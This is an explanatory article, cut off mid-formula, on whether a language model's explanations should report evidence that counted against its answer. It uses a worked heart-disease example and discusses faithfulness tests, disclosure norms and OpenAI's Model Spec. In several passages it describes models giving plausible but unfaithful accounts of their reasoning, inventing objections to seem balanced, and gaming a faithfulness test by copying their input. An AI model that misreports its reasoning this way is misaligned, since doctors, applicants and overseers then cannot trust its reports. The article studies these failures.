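# How a language model should report evidence that argued against its own conclusion

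## What it means to report evidence against an answer

A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain its answers in ordinary sentences. When a decision is at all difficult, some of what the model read will usually have counted against its answer. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output, have not settled whether the explanation should mention that evidence or how to check that it does so accurately. These questions matter most when someone acts on the explanation, such as a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis or a judge reading a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

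### A worked case

Suppose a model receives a short description of a patient and must say whether the patient has heart disease. The description mentions chest pain, the patient's age, a normal resting electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and normal cholesterol. The model answers yes, with a probability of 79%. The numbers are invented, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) put questions of this form to 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using patient descriptions based on a heart-disease dataset. In their opening example, two patients differ only in age, and the model gives a different answer for each.

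Odds make it easier to see what each fact contributed. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and 90% means odds of 9. Evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a doctor for whom a fever roughly doubles the odds that a patient has the flu, whatever those odds were beforehand. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero when the probability is 50%, positive above that and negative below.

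The weight of a piece of evidence is the amount it adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of a hypothesis. It equals log(P(e | h) / P(e | not h)), the log of the ratio between the probability of the evidence e if the hypothesis h is true and its probability if h is false. The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic rule in *Weight of Evidence* (1985): "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence" equals final log-odds. He compared positive and negative weights of evidence to weights in opposite pans of the scales of justice.

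In the constructed case the model starts at even odds, so its initial natural log-odds are zero. Chest pain adds 2.0, age adds 0.5, the normal ECG subtracts 1.2 and cholesterol adds nothing. The sum is 2.0 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 1.3. Raising e to the power 1.3 gives odds of about 3.7 to 1, which is a probability of 3.7/4.7, or about 79%. Repeating the sum without one of the facts shows how much that fact changed the probability.

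| Description given to the model | Log-odds | Probability of heart disease | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.3 | 79% | Yes |
| Without the ECG | 2.5 | 92% | Yes |
| Without age | 0.8 | 69% | Yes |
| Without chest pain | −0.7 | 33% | No |
| Without cholesterol | 1.3 | 79% | Yes |

Only removing chest pain causes a flip, which is a change in the model's answer, so chest pain is a deciding factor. Removing age or the ECG causes only a shift, which is a change in the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. The shift from removing the ECG is more than twice as large as the shift from removing age, measured in log-odds. The ECG's weight is about five decibans, a unit Alan Turing used to measure evidence. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive.

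*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that counting only how often edits flip the answer can be a poor measure of their influence. An edit that moves an option's probability from 49% to 51% can flip the answer, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may leave the answer unchanged despite having a far larger effect.

The normal ECG is counterevidence, meaning something in the input or in the model's reasoning that lowered the probability of the model's final answer. It is also outweighed evidence, which is counterevidence that didn't change the answer. When there are only two possible answers, all counterevidence is outweighed, because removing it would only make the model more confident in the same answer. With three or more, counterevidence can change the answer. For example, a finding might lower the probability of heart disease from 40% to 38%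 and of acid reflux from 45% to 27%, while raising that of muscle strain from 15% to 35%. This finding is counterevidence to heart disease, but it also makes heart disease the most likely answer in place of acid reflux.

Evidence that is outweighed in one case can decide another. Suppose a second patient resembles the first but has no chest pain. Based on age alone, the model would estimate a 62% chance of heart disease and answer yes. Adding the normal ECG lowers the estimate to 33%, so the model answers no.

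### How closely real models fit the picture

No model outputs a ledger like the one above. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tried to reconstruct one from models' choices. They had models from four families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, choose between pairs of options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. From thousands of these choices they fitted a log-odds formula in which every attribute makes one positive or negative contribution, as the facts about the patient do. On new problems the formula matched the models' choices 80.4% of the time. Because the problems were synthetic and tidy, this result supports the additive picture as little more than a first approximation.

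The models' reports matched the formula less well. When Freedman and Toni asked for the single most important attribute, the models named the one with the largest fitted contribution 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches were near-ties, and in the quarter of cases where the leading attribute stood out most clearly, disagreement fell to 11%. But noise in the formula cannot explain all the rest. In 314 cases of disagreement, deleting the attribute with the largest fitted contribution changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named.

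Two complications arise in this simple setting and in any other. First, the weights of separate pieces of evidence can simply be added only when the pieces are independent of one another, both given the hypothesis and given its negation. Otherwise, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues explain, the weight of each piece depends on which pieces have already been counted. If a model treats a normal ECG as more reassuring in a young patient than in an old one, no single number expresses what the ECG contributed. Second, "without the ECG" can mean different things. Deleting the ECG from the description reduces its contribution to zero, whereas replacing it with an abnormal one might raise the log-odds, so a claim that a fact made a difference is incomplete unless it states the alternative.

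Good was concerned with how a rational person should weigh evidence. The weights in the patient case instead describe how much each fact changed the model's probability, whether or not a cardiologist would agree with them. A test result that the model ignored is therefore not counterevidence in the sense used here, even if it is excellent medical evidence against the diagnosis.

### Explanations, faithful and plausible

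A model can write out its reasons before its answer, in a chain of thought, or afterwards, in a post-hoc explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studies post-hoc explanations with a prompt that already contains the chosen option, followed by the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The model writes the rest, which can't change the answer because the answer has already been given.

Either kind of text can be convincing without being accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. The paper describes confusing the two as dangerous and gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and takes the explanation to show how the model reached the prediction.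 A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They argue that checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not measure it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with the system's reasons. Similarly, showing that doctors benefit from hearing about the normal ECG would not establish that the ECG had affected the model.

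Siegel and colleagues further divide faithfulness into explanatory and causal faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the process that led to the decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the reasoning text itself. Only text written before the answer can meet this requirement, so a chain of thought may be causally faithful but a post-hoc explanation cannot be. If the model answers yes and then writes "because of the chest pain and the patient's age, despite the normal ECG", the sentence can have explanatory faithfulness, but it had no effect on the answer. A chain of thought can influence the answer and still omit something else that influenced it.

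Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of requiring strict faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. For counterevidence, the question then becomes which omissions matter.

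### Three failures and a false objection

Discussions of "unfaithful" explanations often run together mistakes that need different tests and probably different remedies.

One failure is to hide a factor that pushed towards the answer. "Yes, because of the chest pain" does this mildly, since it omits age. A more serious example would be a model that reads in the patient's notes that a senior colleague suspects heart disease, raises its probability as a result, and leaves the remark out of its explanation. Studies of hidden hints test for this failure by adding a persuading cue, which is a hint in favour of one option, to the prompt. A hint against an option is called a dissuading cue.

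Another failure is to leave out evidence that was outweighed. Suppose a model answers "Yes, because of the chest pain and the patient's age." This is true, and both facts supported the answer, but the reader can't tell that the ECG lowered the model's confidence in yes from 92%. A test that only checks whether removing a piece of evidence changes the answer can't detect this omission, because the answer is still yes without the ECG.

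Detecting it also requires knowing which parts of the input counted against the answer, and that is hard to establish from outside the model. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) used simple word-counting classifiers to label words in film reviews, news items and short encyclopedia-style descriptions as supporting or contradicting evidence, then checked which of them the language model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned in its explanations. It mentioned fewer contradicting words when its answer was correct than when it was wrong. Such words do seem to affect the model's answers. Deleting the strongest of them from news items raised its accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 85.4% when Patil deleted random words. But the labels come from the classifier, so when the classifier and the language model disagree about the answer, a word labeled "contradicting" may have supported the language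 model's choice.

An explanation can also mention a factor but misstate whether it supported the answer. "Yes, the chest pain, the patient's age and the ECG all point to heart disease" mentions every fact that mattered, but presents one that counted against the diagnosis as support for it. In *Scientific Explanation* (1989), the philosopher Paul Humphreys describes a man, Albert, who catches bubonic plague, is given the antibiotic tetracycline and dies. Humphreys writes that it would be absurd to explain the death by the infection and the tetracycline together, since Albert died because of the infection, despite the tetracycline. Tests that only search an explanation for a word don't distinguish "because" from "despite", a limitation that Siegel and colleagues acknowledge in their own test.

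Finally, a model can report an objection that never affected it. The answer "Yes, although the patient's cholesterol is normal" sounds careful, but it is misleading if the cholesterol result had no effect on the model's answer. This error is the opposite of an omission, and a test that penalises only omissions encourages it. Siegel and colleagues observe that a model could get a perfect score on one such test by repeating its entire input as the explanation.

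### Where the disagreement lies

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an explanation should include factors that opposed the outcome. Under Wesley Salmon's statistical relevance model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, an explanation cites all and only the factors that change the probability of an outcome, including those that lower it. Humphreys considers a patient who dies of an infection despite taking tetracycline. He holds that the drug is not part of the explanation proper, but that mentioning it shows the infection had to overcome something. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, drawing on a survey of more than 250 papers about explanation, recommend including only the most relevant facts, which leaves open whether to include opposing evidence such as a normal ECG.

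There are four competing views about language models' explanations. The first is that a model should give a two-sided report, which names the main considerations for and against the answer and says why one side prevailed. The second is that it should name only what decided the answer, which for this patient is the chest pain. The third is that an explanation should have simulatability, meaning that it lets an observer predict the model's answers to similar inputs. On this view, the explanation can include the ECG whenever mentioning it improves those predictions. The fourth and most sceptical view is that nobody should rely on a model's own account, and that anyone who wants to know how the ECG affected the answer should examine the model by other means, such as by changing the ECG and running the model again.

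This is partly a dispute about what readers are entitled to know, but much of it depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether models leave counterevidence out of their explanations as often as they seem to. The second is whether training can reward them for reporting it honestly without also rewarding objections like the one about cholesterol. The third is whether doctors make better decisions when they hear that the ECG counted against the diagnosis than when they hear only about the chest pain.

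## The view that a model should report what counted on both sides

Supporters of two-sided reports argue that an explanation can mislead its reader even if everything in it is true. For example, the model estimates a 79% chance of heart disease for the patient in the worked case, and 92% for a second patient with the same chest pain, age and cholesterol who has not had an ECG. It could truthfully explain both answers with the sentence "Yes, because of the chest pain and the patient's age". But if its probabilities are accurate, the model is nearly three times as likely to be wrong about the first patient, and a doctor couldn't learn that from the sentence.

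Stating the probability would solve only part of this problem, because a probability of 79% can come from weak evidence that all points the same way or from strong evidence that conflicts. The difference matters to a doctor who knows something the model doesn't. Suppose she thinks a normal resting ECG deserves only a third of the weight the model gave it. The ECG would then subtract 0.4 from the log-odds instead of 1.2, and the probability would rise to 89%. She can make this correction only if she knows roughly how much the ECG lowered the estimate.

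She also can't tell from a one-sided explanation what the model did with the ECG. It may have overlooked the result, read it and given it no weight, or weighed it and judged the chest pain to be stronger evidence. She can at least look at the ECG herself, but someone who asks a model to search hundreds of pages of medical records may never see the evidence that the explanation omits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence in a model's outputs. An accurate but selective explanation can have the same effect.

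### What scientists, lawyers and intelligence analysts must disclose

Several professions already treat this kind of omission as a fault. In *Cargo Cult Science*, the physicist Feynman (1974) told Caltech graduates about an advertisement claiming that Wesson Oil doesn't soak through food. The claim was true, but no oil soaks through food at one temperature and every oil does at another, so the advertisement gave the false impression that Wesson Oil was special. Feynman did not call the advertisement dishonest, but he held scientists to a higher standard, under which "details that could throw doubt on your interpretation must be given". He said they should report facts that disagree with their theory, other possible causes of their results, and how they ruled those causes out.

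Feynman's reason was that other people need all of the information to judge a scientist's contribution, and he thought scientists had the same duty to laypeople. A doctor similarly needs the evidence on both sides to judge a model's diagnosis. But Feynman asked scientists to disclose doubtful details only "if you know them". A scientist can look up a discarded measurement in a notebook, while a model may have no comparable record of how the ECG affected its answer.

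Disclosing evidence also does not correct a mistake in how it was weighed. Robert Millikan's figure for the electron's charge was slightly too low, and Feynman described how physicists who later measured the charge looked harder for errors in results far above Millikan's than in results close to it. A physicist could have listed every reason for rejecting a high result and believed them all. A model could likewise report the ECG but give it too little weight, although the doctor would then have a chance to notice.

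Lawyers have a narrower but enforceable duty. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that US states adapt. Under Rule 3.3(a)(2), reproduced in Bradford Tax Institute's *Rule 3.3*, a lawyer must not knowingly "fail to disclose to the tribunal legal authority in the controlling jurisdiction" that is directly adverse to the client and that opposing counsel has not disclosed. In an example from ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority*, an attorney who finds a damaging case that the other side has missed must cite it. According to a comment on the rule from the Nebraska Judicial Branch, a lawyer need not give a "disinterested exposition of the law", and the North Carolina State Bar limits the duty to authority that is controlling for the court in question.

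If even a paid advocate must reveal the most damaging precedent, a model that is supposed to be impartial has less excuse for leaving out the ECG. The analogy fails in another respect, because this part of the rule covers only law, and in an ordinary trial a lawyer can generally leave damaging facts for the other side to raise. A doctor reading an explanation has no opposing counsel to raise them. Paragraph (d) of the same rule is a better match because it applies to hearings where only one side appears, and it requires the lawyer to tell the court all the material facts, including unfavourable ones.

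Intelligence analysts resemble models more closely, since they advise people who will make the decision and may never see the raw material. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies, and its *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires their reports to "acknowledge significant supporting and contrary information affecting judgments". Analysts must also put their main message first, assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, identify developments that would change their judgments. The standards define "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. On that scale, the normal ECG lowers the probability of heart disease from "very likely" to "likely", so an analyst could hardly dismiss it as insignificant.

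ODNI also regularly reviews finished reports. A reviewer can compare an analyst's report with the underlying intelligence and find what the analyst left out, just as a judge can look up a precedent. A model's report also makes a claim about the model itself, that the ECG lowered the probability it assigned to heart disease. A model could meet ODNI's standard by listing every finding that a cardiologist would count against the diagnosis, including findings that had no effect on its answer. The professional norms support telling readers about contrary evidence, but they do little to help readers check whether that evidence affected the model.

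### OpenAI's rules on omission

OpenAI has adopted a similar norm in its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) defined lying by omission as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". It also told models not to pursue an agenda of their own through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". In one example, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI rejected an answer that listed only reasons to adopt, and approved one that gave the advantages and drawbacks of both.

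These passages are mostly about how a model presents a subject, and they apply less directly to how it explains its own decisions. The closest instruction is to be forthright about its confidence and about anything a reasonable user "might find surprising or consequential", which probably includes the fall from 92% to 79%. But the definition of lying by omission covers only deliberate withholding, and a model that leaves out the ECG because its training favoured tidy explanations may not be doing so deliberately. OpenAI also let developers and users override the rule with explicit instructions, and ranked lies of omission as less bad than outright false statements.

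The company has revised the document at least twice since then, in August and October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the current version, dated 29 October 2026, is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with its predecessor and judged them "philosophically and practically similar".

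A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), describes a new provision in OpenAI's Model Spec that when several approaches are reasonable, the model should briefly set out the important trade-offs if the user would probably want to compare them. The report also notes that OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so the Spec is evidence of what OpenAI wants, not of what its models do.

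### Two ways to build both sides into the system

Rules like OpenAI's depend on the model to choose what to disclose. In 2021, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues proposed calculating the explanation instead, using weights of evidence, as in the worked case. Their method starts with an answer's probability before any evidence, groups related inputs into items a person would recognise, and calculates the weight of each item. The doctor sees the positive and negative weights side by side, so the ECG appears without anyone deciding to mention it.

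When there are more than two possible answers, the method shows that evidence for one answer is always evidence for it over some alternative. The finding described earlier lowered the probability of heart disease from 40% to 38% and of acid reflux from 45% to 27%, and raised the probability of muscle strain from 15% to 35%. Its weight for heart disease compared with both alternatives together is about −0.1, which is almost nothing. Compared with acid reflux alone, the weight is +0.5, and compared with muscle strain alone, it is −0.9. A report that the finding "counted against heart disease" would omit most of this. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues handle several options by breaking the explanation into a series of comparisons, each with its own weights.

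The method is hard to apply to a language model because it requires an estimate of how often each piece of evidence would occur if a given answer were correct. Researchers can estimate this from past cases when the input is a table with a few dozen columns, but the same ECG result can appear in a doctor's notes in many different wordings. Deleting the result and running the model again, as in the worked case, is a rough substitute. The weights the method gives to the evidence also leave out the medical reasoning. Some of the machine-learning practitioners who tried the method struggled with the idea of a prior probability.

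The computer scientist Tim Miller made a more radical proposal in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller argues that people often ignore recommendations or follow them blindly, and that explanations have not solved this because people don't engage with them enough. In his alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, the system makes no recommendation. A doctor, for example, chooses a diagnosis to consider, such as heart disease, and the system shows her the evidence for and against it. She can do the same for acid reflux and muscle strain before deciding. Making no recommendation removes one reason the system might present evidence selectively.

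But evaluative AI also leaves something out when it hides the model's estimate. If the model diagnoses heart disease more accurately than the doctor, its estimate of 79% may be the most useful thing it could give her. Evaluative AI is also of little use when no person is making the decision, for example when a model sorts thousands of insurance claims and must explain a rejection afterwards. A two-sided report keeps the recommendation and adds the case against it.

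### A two-sided report for the heart patient

For the patient in the worked case, such a report might read:

> Heart disease is likely (79%). The main reason is the chest pain, without which I would estimate 33% and answer no. The patient's age also counts in favour, but less, since without it I would estimate 69%. The normal resting ECG counts against heart disease, and without it I would estimate 92%. The ECG didn't change the answer because the chest pain counted for more. Another finding as reassuring as the ECG would bring the estimate close to 50%.

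The report omits cholesterol because it had no effect. It gives the size of each effect as a change in probability, since few doctors think in log-odds. These changes cannot be added together, because the effect of removing one fact depends on the other facts. Each is still a prediction that someone can test by deleting the fact and running the model again.

The explanation of why the ECG was outweighed is deliberately minimal. Adding that some people with heart disease have a normal resting ECG would make it more satisfying. That fact is true, but the model may not have relied on it, and deleting the ECG wouldn't show whether it had. The sentence about what would change the answer has a similar weakness because it assumes that the effects of findings simply add up. A second finding might overlap with the ECG and so lower the estimate by less. A careful model would name a specific test and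 estimate the effect of each result.

### Length, false balance and invented objections

Length is a fair objection. The report above has 76 words, compared with ten for "Yes, because of the chest pain and the patient's age", and a real patient's notes might contain a hundred relevant facts. But much of the extra text is optional. A 16-word version keeps the most important counterevidence: "Likely (79%), mainly because of the chest pain. The normal ECG lowered the estimate from 92%". OpenAI's 2025 advice on disclosing side effects was to give the key points first and more detail on request, which would work equally well here.

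Another worry is false balance. If a report lists one fact for the diagnosis and one against it, a reader may take the two as equal. OpenAI addresses this problem by asking models to give each view attention in proportion to its support and to avoid "false neutrality". Its example of a bad answer treats whether tall people should be allowed to play sports as a complex question. ODNI similarly tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Supporters of two-sided reports can reply that false balance comes from leaving out how much each fact changed the estimate. A doctor who reads that the ECG lowered the estimate from 92% to 79% has little reason to think the evidence was evenly matched.

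A size threshold might answer both complaints. The model would report a consideration only if removing it changed the probability by more than a set amount, but the scale used to measure the change matters. Suppose the other evidence were so strong that the model was 99.9% sure of heart disease even with the normal ECG. Removing the ECG would add 1.2 to the log-odds but raise the probability only to 99.97%, so a threshold in log-odds would keep the ECG in the report and one in percentage points would drop it. Dropping it seems sensible for this patient. But the ECG more than triples the chance of error, from 0.03% to 0.1%, and a change of that size would matter to a blood bank screening millions of donations. OpenAI's word "materially" usefully ties the threshold to the reader's decision, though somebody still has to work out what is material in each case.

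Thresholds have a worse problem with small pieces of evidence that add up. If ten minor findings each subtract 0.2 from the log-odds, a threshold of 0.5, which the patient's age would just meet, excludes all ten. Together they could have lowered the probability from 96% to 79%, yet the report would contain no counterevidence. Duplicates cause a similar failure. If the normal ECG appears in both the cardiologist's letter and the nurse's notes, deleting either one may change nothing, so the threshold could exclude both. A model could avoid both errors by grouping related facts and reporting the combined effect of whatever it leaves out on each side. With that addition, a threshold largely resolves the complaint about length. It also removes trivial objections, but the report still needs to give the sizes of the remaining ones to prevent false balance.

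No threshold stops a model from inventing objections, because the model can invent their sizes too. If developers reward explanations for sounding balanced, a model can easily add "although the patient's cholesterol is normal." Supporters can answer that requiring sizes makes such inventions easier to catch. The vague phrase is hard to refute, whereas "without the normal cholesterol I would have estimated 85%" is false if the model's estimate stays at 79% when someone deletes the cholesterol result. Few doctors will check this, so developers or outside auditors would have to do it on a sample of cases.

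The objection still has force against current models. In the simple choices that Freedman and Toni tested, models often failed to name even the single most influential attribute. A two-sided report requires more, because the model must identify several considerations and give the direction and size of each.

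## The view that a model should name only what decided the answer

Supporters of a narrower view think a model should name only the deciding factor, the one whose removal changes the answer, instead of giving a two-sided report. For the heart patient, the model would answer "Yes, because of the chest pain", which anyone can check by deleting the chest pain from the input and running the model again.

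The narrower rule also forbids invented objections. A model breaks it by writing "Although the patient's cholesterol is normal" when the cholesterol result did not decide the answer, even if the phrase sounds careful.

### How people choose which causes to mention

Research on how people explain things to one another supports this view. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a very large number. One example is a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident. It contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the death, but people mention only a few of them.

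According to Miller, people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. He quotes a rule from the philosopher Peter Lipton that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q happened. The second patient is the same age as the first and has the same normal ECG but no chest pain, and the model answers no. Chest pain is the only difference between the two patients. The ECG can't explain why the model gave different answers, because both patients had the same result.

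But a different foil can make the ECG relevant. If a doctor wants to know why the estimate is 79% rather than 92%, the ECG is the whole explanation and the chest pain is irrelevant. Contrast therefore justifies leaving out the ECG only for readers who are asking about the answer and not about the model's confidence. Supporters of the narrower view can reply that a doctor who cares about confidence can ask a second question, but she may not think to ask it if nothing in the first explanation suggests there was evidence against the answer.

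Miller also concluded that explanations work better when they cite causes rather than probabilities. Readers may therefore not want the five percentages in the two-sided report on the heart patient, although most of those percentages describe the effect of a cause.

However, how people select causes is a poor guide to what influenced a model. Miller describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants about a Mr. Jones, who was killed when a truck hit his car. Participants imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". When in the story he had taken an unusual route home, they tended to wish he had taken the normal one. When he had instead left work early, more of them wished he had left on time. Participants who imagined being the truck driver's relatives more often changed something the driver had done. Every one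 of these events was necessary for the accident, but participants chose among them based on what was unusual and whose side they took.

A model that copied these habits might omit a normal ECG because it is normal and name chest pain because it is striking, regardless of which findings affected its answer. Its explanations would be plausible but not faithful. The narrower view is therefore defensible only if the model selects factors by their effect on its answer.

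### The reasons a lender must give

US credit law applies this principle to millions of decisions. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender's statement of reasons for refusing an application must be specific and "indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action" (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*). The bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

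The commentary puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it sounds odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice has to include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

Lenders may choose the principal reasons in several ways. One method in the commentary uses people who only just passed as the foil and compares the applicant with them. The scores below are invented, and the pass mark is 55.

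| Factor | Applicant's score | Average among those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| Time at current address | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| Income | 30 | 22 | +8 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | −12 |

Repayment history is the main reason for refusal, followed by time at the current address. Only repayment history strictly decided the refusal, because raising it to the average would give a total of 59 and a pass, while raising time at the address would give only 49. Income is evidence against the refusal, and the rule doesn't require the lender to mention it. The sample notice in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* is a checklist of possible shortcomings, such as "Temporary or irregular employment".

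This suits an applicant who wants to know what to fix. It is less useful to one who suspects that the lender misread her income, since the notice looks the same whether the lender weighed her income correctly or overlooked it. The lender doesn't have to say which way a factor counted either, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". That omission is harmless when every factor listed is a reason for refusal, but it would matter in an explanation that mixed evidence for and against.

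### When several reasons each suffice

The narrower view has trouble with decisions that have more than one sufficient reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example from US public housing rules. A family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone disqualifies it. When asked to explain the refusal, the model Gemma-4-12B cited the assets and the correct regulation. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the housing authority would refuse it again because of the home.

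Neither fact is a deciding factor as defined above, because removing either one leaves the refusal in place. A model that strictly followed the rule "name only what decided the answer" would therefore have nothing to report, and a looser reading of the rule allows an explanation that is true but doesn't help the family.

To measure how often this happens, Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs and had 20 models explain refusals. The rules covered food assistance, student aid, public housing and access to computer systems. An explanation has "recourse validity" if changing the facts it cites, without changing what the person asked for, could reverse the decision. When a refusal has several independent reasons, the explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from each. In six of the seven rule systems, no single reason was enough to meet this standard in at least 95% of the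 refusals with two or more reasons.

The most capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse-valid explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals selected for having several reasons. The 11 smallest open models did so for 23% to 70%. All the models did worse as the number of reasons increased. With at least four independent reasons, most of the leading models and the open models that reasoned before answering fell below 80%.

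The small models also chose badly among the reasons available. Arunkumar compared their explanations with random selections of the same number of relevant facts, and the explanations from all 11 models offered recourse less often than the random selections did. The leading models did about as well as random selection, which suggests they succeeded by citing more of the relevant facts rather than by picking better ones.

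Checking that an explanation's cited reasons are correct doesn't show whether the explanation offers recourse. Arunkumar tested whether citing a true reason distinguished explanations that offered recourse from those that didn't, and it scored 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-6 Luna, acting as a judge, scored only 0.62 when rating whether the reasons were correct, but 0.97 when rating whether acting on the explanation would work.

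Even recourse validity overstates how useful the explanations are, because it only requires that some change to the cited facts would lead to approval. Arunkumar told three open models to state exactly what the applicant should change. The models proposed a usable change in 81% to 86% of explanations, but making that change led to approval in only 17% to 21%.

Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. The small models then cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and for ten of the 11 a smaller share of those facts was relevant. Arunkumar points out that if more than four reasons independently justify a refusal, a lender could follow the CFPB's advice about four reasons and still leave the applicant with no way to succeed.

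These models were explaining a program's decisions, not their own. The reasons they left out also supported the refusal, so those reasons were not counterevidence. The results are still a reason to revise the narrower view. A better version would have the model name the smallest set of facts that would reverse the answer if they all changed. That set includes both the assets and the home for the family, and still only the chest pain for the heart patient.

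### Inserting a word to see whether the explanation mentions it

Supporters of the narrower view can test it by changing the model's input. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Counterfactual Test, which adds something to the input that changes the answer and then checks whether the new explanation mentions the addition.

In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony. The second is "A tall person in a suit", and the model answers "neutral". The researchers then insert "blue" before "suit", and the answer changes to "contradiction". The model's new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", fails because it doesn't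 mention "blue".

In symbols, let x be the original input, W the inserted words and x′ the input with W added. Let f(x) be the model's answer to x, and e′ its explanation of the answer to x′. The explanation is unfaithful if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and e′ contains none of W.

If the answer stays the same, the test draws no conclusion about the explanation.

Atanasova and colleagues trained a second model to find insertions that would change the answer, and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. They tested versions of T5-base, a small language model, on three collections of questions. On e-SNLI, which uses pairs of sentences, between 41% and 60% of the explanations left out the inserted words that had changed the answer. On the other two, which test common sense, between 67% and 88% did.

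Atanasova and colleagues warned against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the test covers only the insertions that the search finds. An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the sentence. They thought this was rare and argued that an explanation should mention the word anyway.

Their second test checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the answer. The researchers build a new input from those reasons and run the model on it. When the model had to pick which of two sentences defies common sense, its answer changed in 23% to 40% of cases, depending on how they had trained it.

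For the heart patient, the equivalent test is to tell the model only about the chest pain. The log-odds would be 2.0, a probability of 88%, so the model would still answer yes and the explanation would pass. An explanation that added "despite the normal ECG" would also pass, because chest pain and a normal ECG together give log-odds of 0.8, or 69%. The test therefore can't distinguish the narrower explanation from one that includes the counterevidence.

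### Copying the input, and a graded test

A model can pass the Counterfactual Test by copying the whole input into its explanation, even if it cannot identify what decided its answer. For the heart patient, it could answer "Yes, because of the chest pain, the patient's age, the ECG and the cholesterol", and it would pass whichever of these had changed the answer. In a later paper, Siegel and colleagues prove that even a model that answers at random can get a perfect score this way.

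This loophole is the best argument for selection. The doctor already has the patient's notes, so an explanation that repeats them doesn't tell her which findings mattered. As Siegel and colleagues argued in 2024, a useful explanation has to mention things that had a large effect and leave out things that had little.

They proposed the Correlational Counterfactual Test, or CCT, which compares the explanations of many edited inputs. For each insertion, the test measures how far the model's probabilities moved, using the total variation distance, or TVD. If P(x) is the probability of option x before the insertion and Q(x) is its probability afterwards, then

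TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

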